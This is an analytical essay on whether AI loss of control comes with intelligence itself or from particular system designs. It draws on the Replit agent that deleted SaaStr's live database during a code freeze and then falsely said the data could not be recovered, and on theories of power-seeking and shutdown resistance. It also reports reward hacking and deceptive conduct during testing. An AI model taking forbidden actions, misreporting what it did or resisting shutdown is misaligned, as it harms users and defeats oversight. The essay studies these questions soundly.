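# Is loss of control a property of intelligence or of particular AI systems? How the framing affects public debate and accountability

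## What is being claimed when an AI is said to be out of control

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers, companies and regulators apply the term to events of very different sizes, from a chatbot that ignores a rule to the hypothetical end of human authority over machines. They also disagree about whether it is something to expect of any sufficiently intelligent system or a fault in a particular product made by particular people. Both descriptions appeared within days of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Both had also been applied a year earlier to a much smaller event, which is easier to analyze.

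### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software trade, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that on the ninth day the agent deleted SaaStr's live database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his permission. By SaaStr's account, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it by hand.

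Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes its replies that it "panicked instead of thinking" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". When asked to rate the damage on a 100-point scale of data catastrophe, it answered 95. These replies are weak evidence of why the deletion command ran, even though they read like a flustered employee's confession. A language model generated them on request after the event, and such apologies are common in the writing from which these models learn.

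Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a different kind of explanation on 20 July. The company had not separated the database developers use for testing from the one real users depend on. He wrote that it was now rolling out automatic separation "to prevent this categorically". According to TechTarget, he similarly attributed the false statement about recovery to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documents. SaaStr agreed with him about the main cause. In its post-mortem, it listed the shared database first among five problems and conceded some fault, with a question mark, because nobody there had imagined that test and live data were stored together.

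These accounts are compatible but emphasise different facts. One is that the agent ran a command nobody had authorised, and the other is that it had access to the live database.

### Framing

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain features of a situation and making them prominent in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example is American news coverage that used the cold war frame, which singled out certain foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements.

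The agent does at least three of them in its replies. It describes the problem as a betrayal of trust, gives panic as the cause, and blames itself. It suggests no remedy, except perhaps to stop trusting it. Masad describes the problem as an unsafe default, attributes it to a missing separation, and proposes adding that separation as the remedy. His moral judgment is that the deletion was "unacceptable", and he adds that it should never be possible. The agent is still the grammatical subject of his sentence about the deletion, but by saying "possible" he places the failing with whoever arranged things so that it could happen.

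Entman stresses that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described, just as accurately, as one in which 400 would die. The Replit accounts differ more than these two descriptions do, because they select different facts instead of rewording the same ones. Entman also warns against assuming that a frame works on everybody, since people with firm views can resist it.

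People who build AI also need frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is based on 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It argues that four difficulties lead people to adopt particular frames, and one of these is assigning responsibility for what AI does to society.

### Agents, rewards and safeguards

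Judging between accounts like these requires some knowledge of how an agent works. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's operation as a loop in *The Missing Boundary*. The agent receives an observation, adds it to its working context (roughly, the text it has in view) and picks an action. The result of that action becomes the next observation.

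A language model sits at the centre of the loop. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text. They then train it by reward. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the behaviour down as rules. As a result, the model can engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by altering a test instead of repairing the program it tests.

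It also means that an instruction such as "Make no changes", which enters the agent's context, makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A technical block outside the model stops the forbidden command whatever the model produces. Developers use both kinds of safeguard. They train models to refuse some requests, and they also monitor actions, limit access and isolate the system from things it could damage. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and SaaStr found that Replit's architecture gave him no way to enforce it.

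An experiment by Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab shows how much this can matter. They gave five agent models legitimate tasks in 16 simulated work settings, always with a permitted way to reach the goal. Agents on long tasks have to work from summaries of their own history, and in some runs the researchers left the prohibitions out of the summary. In those runs, when a forbidden action was also available, the agents took it 55 per cent of the time in the main study and 62 per cent in ten further settings. When the researchers restored the prohibitions, the rate in those ten settings fell to zero, although the forbidden action was still available. Neither Lemkin's account nor Masad's establishes whether Lemkin's warnings were still in the Replit agent's context when it ran the deletion.

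### What counts as losing control

Whether Lemkin lost control of an AI depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two definitions that came out of long consultations. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *Playbook* applies both definitions to a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, as happened to SaaStr. The case meets the European definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not meet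 the other because regaining control was simple.

They also noticed that the report's wording didn't settle whether loss of control includes cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has since included cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase and applies it both when people passively cede control and when systems actively undermine it. The Replit deletion doesn't come close to meeting any of these definitions.

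Ying and colleagues take the opposite approach, defining loss of control as an agent taking an action that its operator has not authorised, where the action changes something in the outside world and nothing interrupts the change. Intentions do not count, and neither do attempts that a safeguard blocks. What happened to SaaStr's database is a clear example.

The term is used loosely, and an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". One way to make it more precise is to grade events. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic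 harm, adapting a threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. On this scale, Replit's deletion is a very small deviation.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether control has been lost then depends on whose goals are considered, and at what level. Lemkin failed to keep his data untouched during the freeze, but he eventually achieved the more basic goal of having his data at all. Replit's management never lost the ability to change its product. This definition is clearer than most of the literature, but it cannot by itself identify anything peculiar to AI, since Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a very long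 time.

Definitions can also favor one side before any argument starts, as two from the list that Stix and colleagues collected show. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document, emphasizes the system's capability, describing a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts" to contain its impact. A RAND report emphasizes human failure, describing situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an AI.

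Whoever classifies a loss-of-control event also partly determines the remedy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides events into adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones with structural causes. Adversarial events call for escalating countermeasures, while accidental ones call for something like a circuit breaker.

### Four claims

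"The AI was out of control" can express any of four claims. People often move from one to another without noticing.

The general claim is that sufficiently capable goal-pursuing systems tend to escape control however people build them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is a typical proponent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that a system with some autonomy can never be fully controllable, because people cannot reliably control what they cannot predict. Others base the claim on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. On this reading, the Replit deletion is an early, weak example of a system breaking a human prohibition in pursuit of its task. It is a poor example,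 though, because deleting the database did not help build the app that the agent was supposed to be building, and the agent did not resist when Lemkin stepped in.

The narrower, current-methods claim is that systems made by today's training methods cannot be reliably controlled, whatever may be true of other methods. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has said, "We do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". The word "yet" separates his view from Yampolskiy's. Stuart Russell's view is close to Bengio's, because in *Human Compatible* (2019), as Chin and colleagues read him, the central challenge is matching machine objectives to human values, not intelligence itself. Applied to Replit, the claim is that no instruction, even in capital letters, could have guaranteed obedience, because reward training produces only tendencies. SaaStr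 came close to saying so when it called the unenforceable freeze a continuing problem for every platform of this type. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", which was "as much a feature as a bug", but he did not say whether he meant the products of 2025 or AI in general.

Masad's explanation is an example of the specific-design claim, which attributes a control failure to identifiable choices about a system's architecture, training, testing or deployment. Replit shipped an agent with direct access to live data. Safety engineers tend to think this way because of their training. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method that looks for the causes of an accident in the design, operation and supervision of the whole system around a component. Stix and colleagues lean the same way in their practical advice, which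 concerns where a company deploys a system, what the system can access and what it has permission to do.

The arrival claim concerns people more than machines. It holds that very capable AI is coming whatever any person, company or state decides. Applied to the Replit case, it implies that agents with access to live systems would have reached the market anyway, and that if Replit had held back, a rival's customer would have lost a database instead. Anthis and colleagues cite a review of higher-education journals that found a milder form of the idea, which describes AI as an "imperative change". Stix and colleagues come close to the claim. They argue that unless someone strategically manages technical progress and the economic and strategic incentives to use it, society is highly unlikely to avoid ever facing a loss-of-control threat. A strict believer in arrival would reject that exception.

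### Which claims fit together

If the general claim is true, and no method can control sufficiently capable AI systems, then the current-methods claim is also true for those systems. But the current-methods claim does not imply the general one, because a better method might work where today's training fails.

Explaining one event by a system's specific design is compatible with both claims. If a wooden house burns down because somebody left a pan on the stove, it is still true that wood burns. In the Replit case, separate databases would have protected the live data, though the same agent might well have kept ignoring the freeze. The data would also have survived in the shared database if the agent had reliably obeyed. The loss required both the shared database and the agent's disobedience, so when Masad fixed one, he did not show that the other played no part.

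The claim that a particular failure came from avoidable choices is compatible with the general claim that loss of control comes with intelligence. The two views conflict only when someone claims that every such failure comes from avoidable choices, however capable the system. The Replit episode cannot settle that dispute, because one disobedient agent does not show that disobedience comes with intelligence, and a fix that stops a coding agent from 2025 is little evidence that it would stop a system able to look for a way around it.

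Uuk and colleagues distinguish control from alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives that a given party intends. A misaligned system can still be under control if the measures around it are good enough. Replit's separation of databases is one such measure, because it does not depend on making the agent more obedient.

The arrival claim is independent of the other three. Combined with the general claim, it implies the bleakest view, that uncontrollable systems are coming and nobody can prevent it. Someone who accepts it with the specific-design claim can still hold that much about how these systems are built is open to choice. Even if some company was bound to sell coding agents, Replit did not have to keep test and live data in one database.

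### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Responsible" is as slippery as "control", and four senses of it need keeping apart.

Anything that made a difference to the outcome is causally responsible for it, including the agent's command, Replit's default settings and Lemkin's decision to put real data into an experiment. On most philosophical accounts, moral blame also requires someone who could have known better and acted otherwise. Replit's engineers can meet that condition. Few philosophers would say that a coding agent from 2025 can, even if it writes that it panicked.

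Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain its conduct to others who can judge and sanction it. Masad explained himself in public to a customer who could take his business elsewhere and who, according to Tom's Hardware, had said he would not trust Replit with further projects. The agent's apology resembles this because it contains an explanation and a self-assessment, but no sanction would mean anything to the agent. Liability means being legally required to compensate for harm or subject to punishment for it. A company can be liable without being morally at fault if the law holds it responsible for its products regardless of how careful it was, and it can also behave badly without being liable. In this case, there was little to compensate because the data was recovered.

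An account that is correct in one of these senses can mislead in another. "The agent deleted the database" is true as a statement about causes, but readers who take it as a statement about blame will stop looking for the people who connected the agent to the live data. The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio warned that people debating AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the human autonomy that drives technological harm. They proposed counting the human actors as part of the AI system, so the system that deleted SaaStr's records would include Replit's staff.

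## The argument that capable systems resist control whatever their design

A robot built only to play chess gets no more chess once somebody unplugs it. If it can plan ahead and foresees the unplugging, it has a reason to prevent it, although nobody programmed it to protect itself. The general claim extends this thought from chess to almost any goal, and from one design to all of them. It rests on four premises:

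1. Sufficiently capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. A system achieves most goals more surely if it stays on, gains resources and avoids correction.
3. A sufficiently capable system will find this out and act on it.
4. People cannot reliably prevent it from doing so.

This is a claim about intelligence rather than any particular product, because resistance to control comes from having any goal, not just a bad one.

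### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky and Soares

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore thought that designers could do something about them, and he ended the paper with advice on how to design such systems well.

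In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list of these things resembles Omohundro's and consists of survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Orthogonality implies that nobody can count on a very intelligent system being wise or kind, and the two theses together imply that even a system with a silly goal might not leave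 people alone.

Bostrom attached conditions to both claims. Orthogonality, he explained, concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. He allowed that designers might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thought one devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build. He also listed three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will do, one of which is to look at the goals its designers managed to give it.

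Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case depends largely on training, which they think leaves a system with goals only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded. Similarly, evolution shaped people to seek calories, and people then invented sweeteners that have none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hardly any such goals would be best achieved in a world that still has people in it, that a superintelligence would be able to remove them, and that nobody would get a second try.

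In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's earlier statement, from 2023, that everyone's death is the most likely result of building superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". That qualification makes Yudkowsky's position closer to the claim about current methods than to the general one. Omohundro and Bostrom also left room for a design that avoids the problem. Of the writers considered so far, only Roman Yampolskiy rules out such a design.

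### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the premise about staying switched on.

Suppose that an agent's operators are about to shut it down. The agent can allow this, which leads to one outcome, or prevent it and then choose among three others, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values. To represent that ignorance, draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, one fine-grained enough that ties never happen. Each outcome then has the same chance of coming out highest. Shutdown is highest in one case in four. In the other three cases the agent does best by staying on. If staying on gives it *n* outcomes to choose from, the probability that staying on is best is

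*n* / (*n* + 1).

With ten outcomes that is 91 per cent, and with a thousand it is 99.9 per cent.

The theorem starts from any assignment of values, not necessarily a random one, and rearranges them. If shutdown is worth 4 to an agent and outcomes A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, the agent accepts shutdown. But the same four values can be distributed over the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to A, B or C. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions (which assign a value to each state of the world) when, for any starting values, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They prove that an option is best for most reward functions in this sense when the outcomes it leads to include a relabelled copy of the alternative's outcomes, provided that the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes.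 The version that covers shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power as the value it can expect to reach from a given position, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4. An agent that stays on therefore has more power, whatever it does with that power. In an example based on the video game Pac-Man, they keep the maze and the ghosts but remove the scoring rules. Under most of the reward functions that could replace those rules, the player still does best by not dying straight away.

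More power isn't always the better choice, even in this framework. In a small environment in the paper, one route gives the agent more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best route only a third of the time, because in the other cases it is a detour.

Suppose that developers now train the agent so that, when its operators order a shutdown, it ranks shutdown first in 90 per cent of cases. (An agent that always ranked shutdown first would be useless.) Staying on is then best in only 10 per cent of cases, down from 75, and the figure is still 10 per cent with a thousand other outcomes available.

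The theorem remains true after training, because 18 of the 24 rearrangements still favour staying on. Training changes how often each arrangement occurs, just as loading a die changes how often it lands on six without changing the number of faces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard.

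So the size of the tendency depends on the process that produced the agent's values, and that process is largely a matter of design. The 90 per cent is assumed, not measured, so the example doesn't show that design succeeds. Even 10 per cent is not reassuring, because if a company ran a thousand agents with independently formed values, about a hundred would do best by resisting shutdown. If it ran a thousand copies of one agent, they would share the same values, so either all or none would do best by resisting.

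The paper cautions that the theorem doesn't "mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly addresses the second problem with a version of the result for policies that are only close to optimal. Turner later raised a different problem in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not end up pursuing the reward. If he is right, a theorem about what is best for a given reward function is weak evidence of what a system trained on that function will do.

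### Do capable systems have goals?

Gallow questions whether an intelligent machine has to want anything. It might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to, just as most technology works without desires. The doubt is fair, though he sets it aside for the sake of argument.

The usual reply is that people will build goal-pursuing systems because they are useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems as capabilities advance. This is a good reply, but it makes the premise depend on what developers decide to build. It also leaves open what kind of goal such a system has. The formal results concern an agent that ranks every possible outcome and always picks the option with the highest expected value. Some writers argue that enough optimisation will turn any capable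 agent into this kind of agent. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument, though he uses the same assumption about agents himself.

Many of the goals people give agents are small. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it has a reason not to. In a contrasting case from Bostrom, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to recheck the count forever. It keeps going only because the checking doesn't hinder anything it cares about, whereas extra effort by Gallow's agent would make the milk late. A designer who penalizes the use of time or resources therefore changes the agent's incentive, though setting the right penalty for a more complicated task is a separate problem.

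### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates. The first is that power and resources would be useful to an agent if it had them. The second, which is the only one that predicts behaviour, is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, given the drawbacks, risks and alternatives. Gallow's example is that being a billionaire would help most people, but most people don't try to become one.

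To test this argument, Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to favour either, even if one gains her resources. When she will have further choices to make, she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

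Gallow's even odds and Turner's three in four are compatible. The worked example contains four complete plans: shut down, or stay on and take A, B or C. In Gallow's model each plan is equally likely to be best, and three of the four begin with staying on. The bias towards later choices he describes is thus the same effect that Turner and colleagues proved, and he uses an example to show how little it may amount to. Sia can choose a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette that, if she survives, brings her back to the same choice. All else equal, she will probably play, because more plans begin with playing. A preference for having many possible choices can thus lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth in it but is "mostly false".

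Tarsney defends more of it. He too starts from an agent with randomly generated values, under three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of values is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is strictly more likely to take the larger option. Survival is roughly like this, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever its death would have brought about. If the larger option lets the agent do at least a little better by any values it might have, the agent takes that option with probability 1.

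Real choices seldom look like that, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of such options by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choosing, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a probability of a half instead of a third. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent values, but the argument was meant to work without assumptions about values.

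Tarsney thinks that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive to an agent with almost any values. It may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where trying to gain more is risky. The premise is therefore strongest for a kind of system that nobody has yet seen. Even for such a system, gaining power need not mean taking it from people. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want conflicting things and none of them gives way.

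Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a tendency to seek power wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no good argument that a wide range of intelligent agents would go that far.

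He also attacks the counting of outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of states. An agent that enters can move about inside but never leave, and it does nothing there except something harmless like counting sheep. In the worked example, replacing shutdown with nine such states makes twelve outcomes in all, and staying on is best in only three of them. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, which gives them an easy solution to the shutdown problem. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what an agent would do, even in the original case.

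One possible answer is that the outcomes open to an agent that stays on, such as building a factory or curing a disease, differ in ways that matter to many goals, while those involving the sheep don't. This seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents have, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such assumptions. Thorstad makes a similar point about a person who helps an old lady across the road. He could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but adding crimes to the list of things he could do does little to make him more likely to commit one.

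Critics also dispute goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This counts against the claim that a rational agent must resist correction, but it leaves open whether an agent that still has a goal, and sees the correction coming, has a reason to resist.

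### Would an intelligent system notice that the command is absurd?

The third premise assumes that a capable system will use what it learns in the service of whatever goal it has. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, argue that this misunderstands intelligence. They describe the fear of rogue AI as the fear of a machine that carries out a harmless request so single-mindedly that it destroys everything in its way. They find this contradictory, because the machine is supposed to be brilliant at everything yet unable to notice that its order is absurd. A chess engine can follow its goal literally because it operates in a closed world, where the goal is fixed and every situation is a legal position. A system with general abilities has to deal with situations that nobody anticipated.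 If circumstances showed that an order was absurd, they argue, a truly general intelligence "would step back and clarify the command itself".

If the orthogonality thesis is true, there is no contradiction, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He anticipated such objections with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Likewise, a system that never questions its orders might not count as generally intelligent, but it could still be very good at carrying them out, and it would be just as dangerous whatever it was called.

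Archer and Suhendra are offering more than a definition. They hold that the ability to question one's plans isn't an extra faculty added to goal-pursuit but "what pursuing a goal in the real world consists of". If so, a system without that ability should be less competent in unfamiliar situations, and therefore less of a threat. This is plausible for questioning means, since an agent that never noticed its plan failing wouldn't get far. But a burglar who finds the locks changed usually reconsiders how to get in, not whether to commit the burglary. To judge that a plan is going wrong, an agent needs some standard of success, and orthogonality leaves open what that standard is. Recognising that an order is absurd means comparing it with what the person who gave it cares about. A system could make that comparison perfectly, and know that its makers would be horrified, without having any motive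 to stop.

Reflection may not make a system easier to control. Archer and Suhendra think responsible agents make their plans their own. A system that did this could question an order to shut down as readily as an order to turn the world into paperclips.

Their objection is stronger against the story of the genie who grants a wish too literally. Modern systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so crude misunderstanding is no longer the most likely failure. Thorstad makes a similar point with an experiment. He told GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people would want, but it is much weaker evidence of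 what the model would do, since the Replit agent also wrote well about its duties after it had deleted the database. Tests in which models act through tools are more informative.

Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" that continue whatever the context has started and can't experience it as absurd. If they are right, today's models might follow a bad plan to the end. They conclude that recent incidents show the limits of AI's generality rather than rogue AI. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with that conclusion because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. For the same reason, it doesn't support treating a real system's goals as if they were picked at random.

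### Can people prevent it?

None of the theorems bears on the last premise, that people cannot reliably stop a system from acting on such incentives. The first argument for this premise is that dangerous goals are hard to detect. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to get more decimals of pi. It cooperates with people as long as that is the best way to get them, and turns on people as soon as it isn't, so its good conduct during testing would reveal nothing about its goal. Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, agrees that a system intending to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans, and that even current systems are difficult to interpret. Tarsney includes a separate premise that nobody can be very confident before deployment that they have trained out an unwanted tendency.

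He also says he isn't sure how hard it will be, and cites other philosophers who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained purely by reward. Some safeguards don't depend on good goals. Replit's separation of its databases, for example, works as long as the agent can't find a way across. Yampolskiy overlooks this kind of protection when he argues that people cannot control what they cannot predict. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can predict that it will be legal. But the open internet has no fixed rules like those of chess, so any limits on a highly capable agent working there have to come from people who may be less inventive than it is.

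The premise is therefore as much about engineering and institutions as intelligence. If it holds only for current methods, it supports the claim about those methods but not the general claim that capable systems resist control whatever their design. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to believe that the premise holds for every method.

The argument establishes a tendency under certain assumptions. If an agent maximises expected value, if its values are no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and if staying on keeps every outcome that shutdown offers and adds others with no drawback, then the agent is more likely to stay on than to accept shutdown. This becomes a certainty only in Tarsney's idealised case, where staying on is better whatever the agent's values. How closely a real system fits these assumptions depends on its training, how much power it can gain and the barriers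 around it.

Developers still can't simply assume the best. Turner and colleagues say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions they describe. A company that can show it has trained its agent well is justified in using the 10 per cent figure from the example. If it can't say what its training has made likely, it has only the count of outcomes to go on, which becomes less favourable with every new option the agent acquires.

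## The argument that control depends on how systems are built and used

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, an agent that pursues a goal and treats it as settled has a reason to resist shutdown. It can act on that reason only through the access people have given it. Designers can at least partly determine whether a system pursues a goal, whether it treats that goal as settled, and what access it has. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their goals. The engineer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio propose getting the benefits of intelligence without building general-purpose agents. Safety engineers would mostly change the organisation around the machine rather than the machine itself.

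### Machines that are unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine optimises it. A capable machine may sacrifice things people care about if the objective leaves them out, and a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone interfere. Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave.

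*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, models the effect of this uncertainty. In an example based on that model, a household robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the owner knows what she wants, she will allow the action when it is good and press the off switch when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by letting her control the switch. A robot that was certain the action was good would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by waiting.

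The owner can also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10 × (0.6 − *e*), which beats going ahead only while *e* is below 40 per cent, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95 per cent sure stops deferring once it estimates that she errs more than 5 per cent of the time. It accepts correction only as long as it estimates that her judgement is more reliable than its own. This is reassuring in a household robot, but less so in a system that reasons better than its owner or has wrongly concluded that it does.

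Making a machine uncertain about its goals is a separate difficulty. Developers don't write down a language model's goals today, so they can't write down uncertain ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish two ways a goal can go wrong. Developers may misspecify it, because saying exactly what counts as unacceptable is as hard as drafting a law without loopholes. Or they may specify it perfectly, but the system may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but not in use. A machine trained to be deferential could also fail in the second way.

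### Capability without a general agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether very capable AI has to be an agent. He describes an economy of AI services, each of which does a bounded job within the time and resources allotted to it. Some of these services would develop others, so the whole could keep improving without any single system having the goal of improving itself. A company looking for a new drug might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to criticise the plan, with people choosing between the options. Each service's task would end when it delivered its result, leaving no further goal that staying switched on would serve.

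But somebody has to coordinate the services, and customers will pay to avoid doing it. Jason Lemkin, for example, wanted a single product to write and run his app, and Replit sold him one. A set of services can also behave like an agent when people connect them closely enough, just as a firm can pursue a takeover that no single department is pursuing.

Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction between intelligence and agency, but they propose a specific system, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain events and estimate how likely they are, not to make anything happen.

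A system that only makes predictions could still influence the world, for instance if its election forecasts changed how people voted. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. They would also ask it about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and companies could use it as a guardrail for other systems. Such a guardrail would have estimated the probability of harm before the Replit agent's deletion command ran, and blocked the command if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. It would have needed information about the freeze and about the database being live.

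They claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They read the evidence as showing that current systems tend to become more prone to deception as computing power increases. If both claims are right, loss of control is not an inherent property of intelligence. But they are proposing a research plan, and nobody has tested their claim about Scientist AI on a system as capable as today's best agents.

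They also accept much of the opposing argument. They think agents are likely to develop self-preservation and power-seeking "no matter the initial goal", but they deny that a highly intelligent system has to be an agent. On their view, loss of control is not a property of intelligence, though it is close to being a property of very capable agents.

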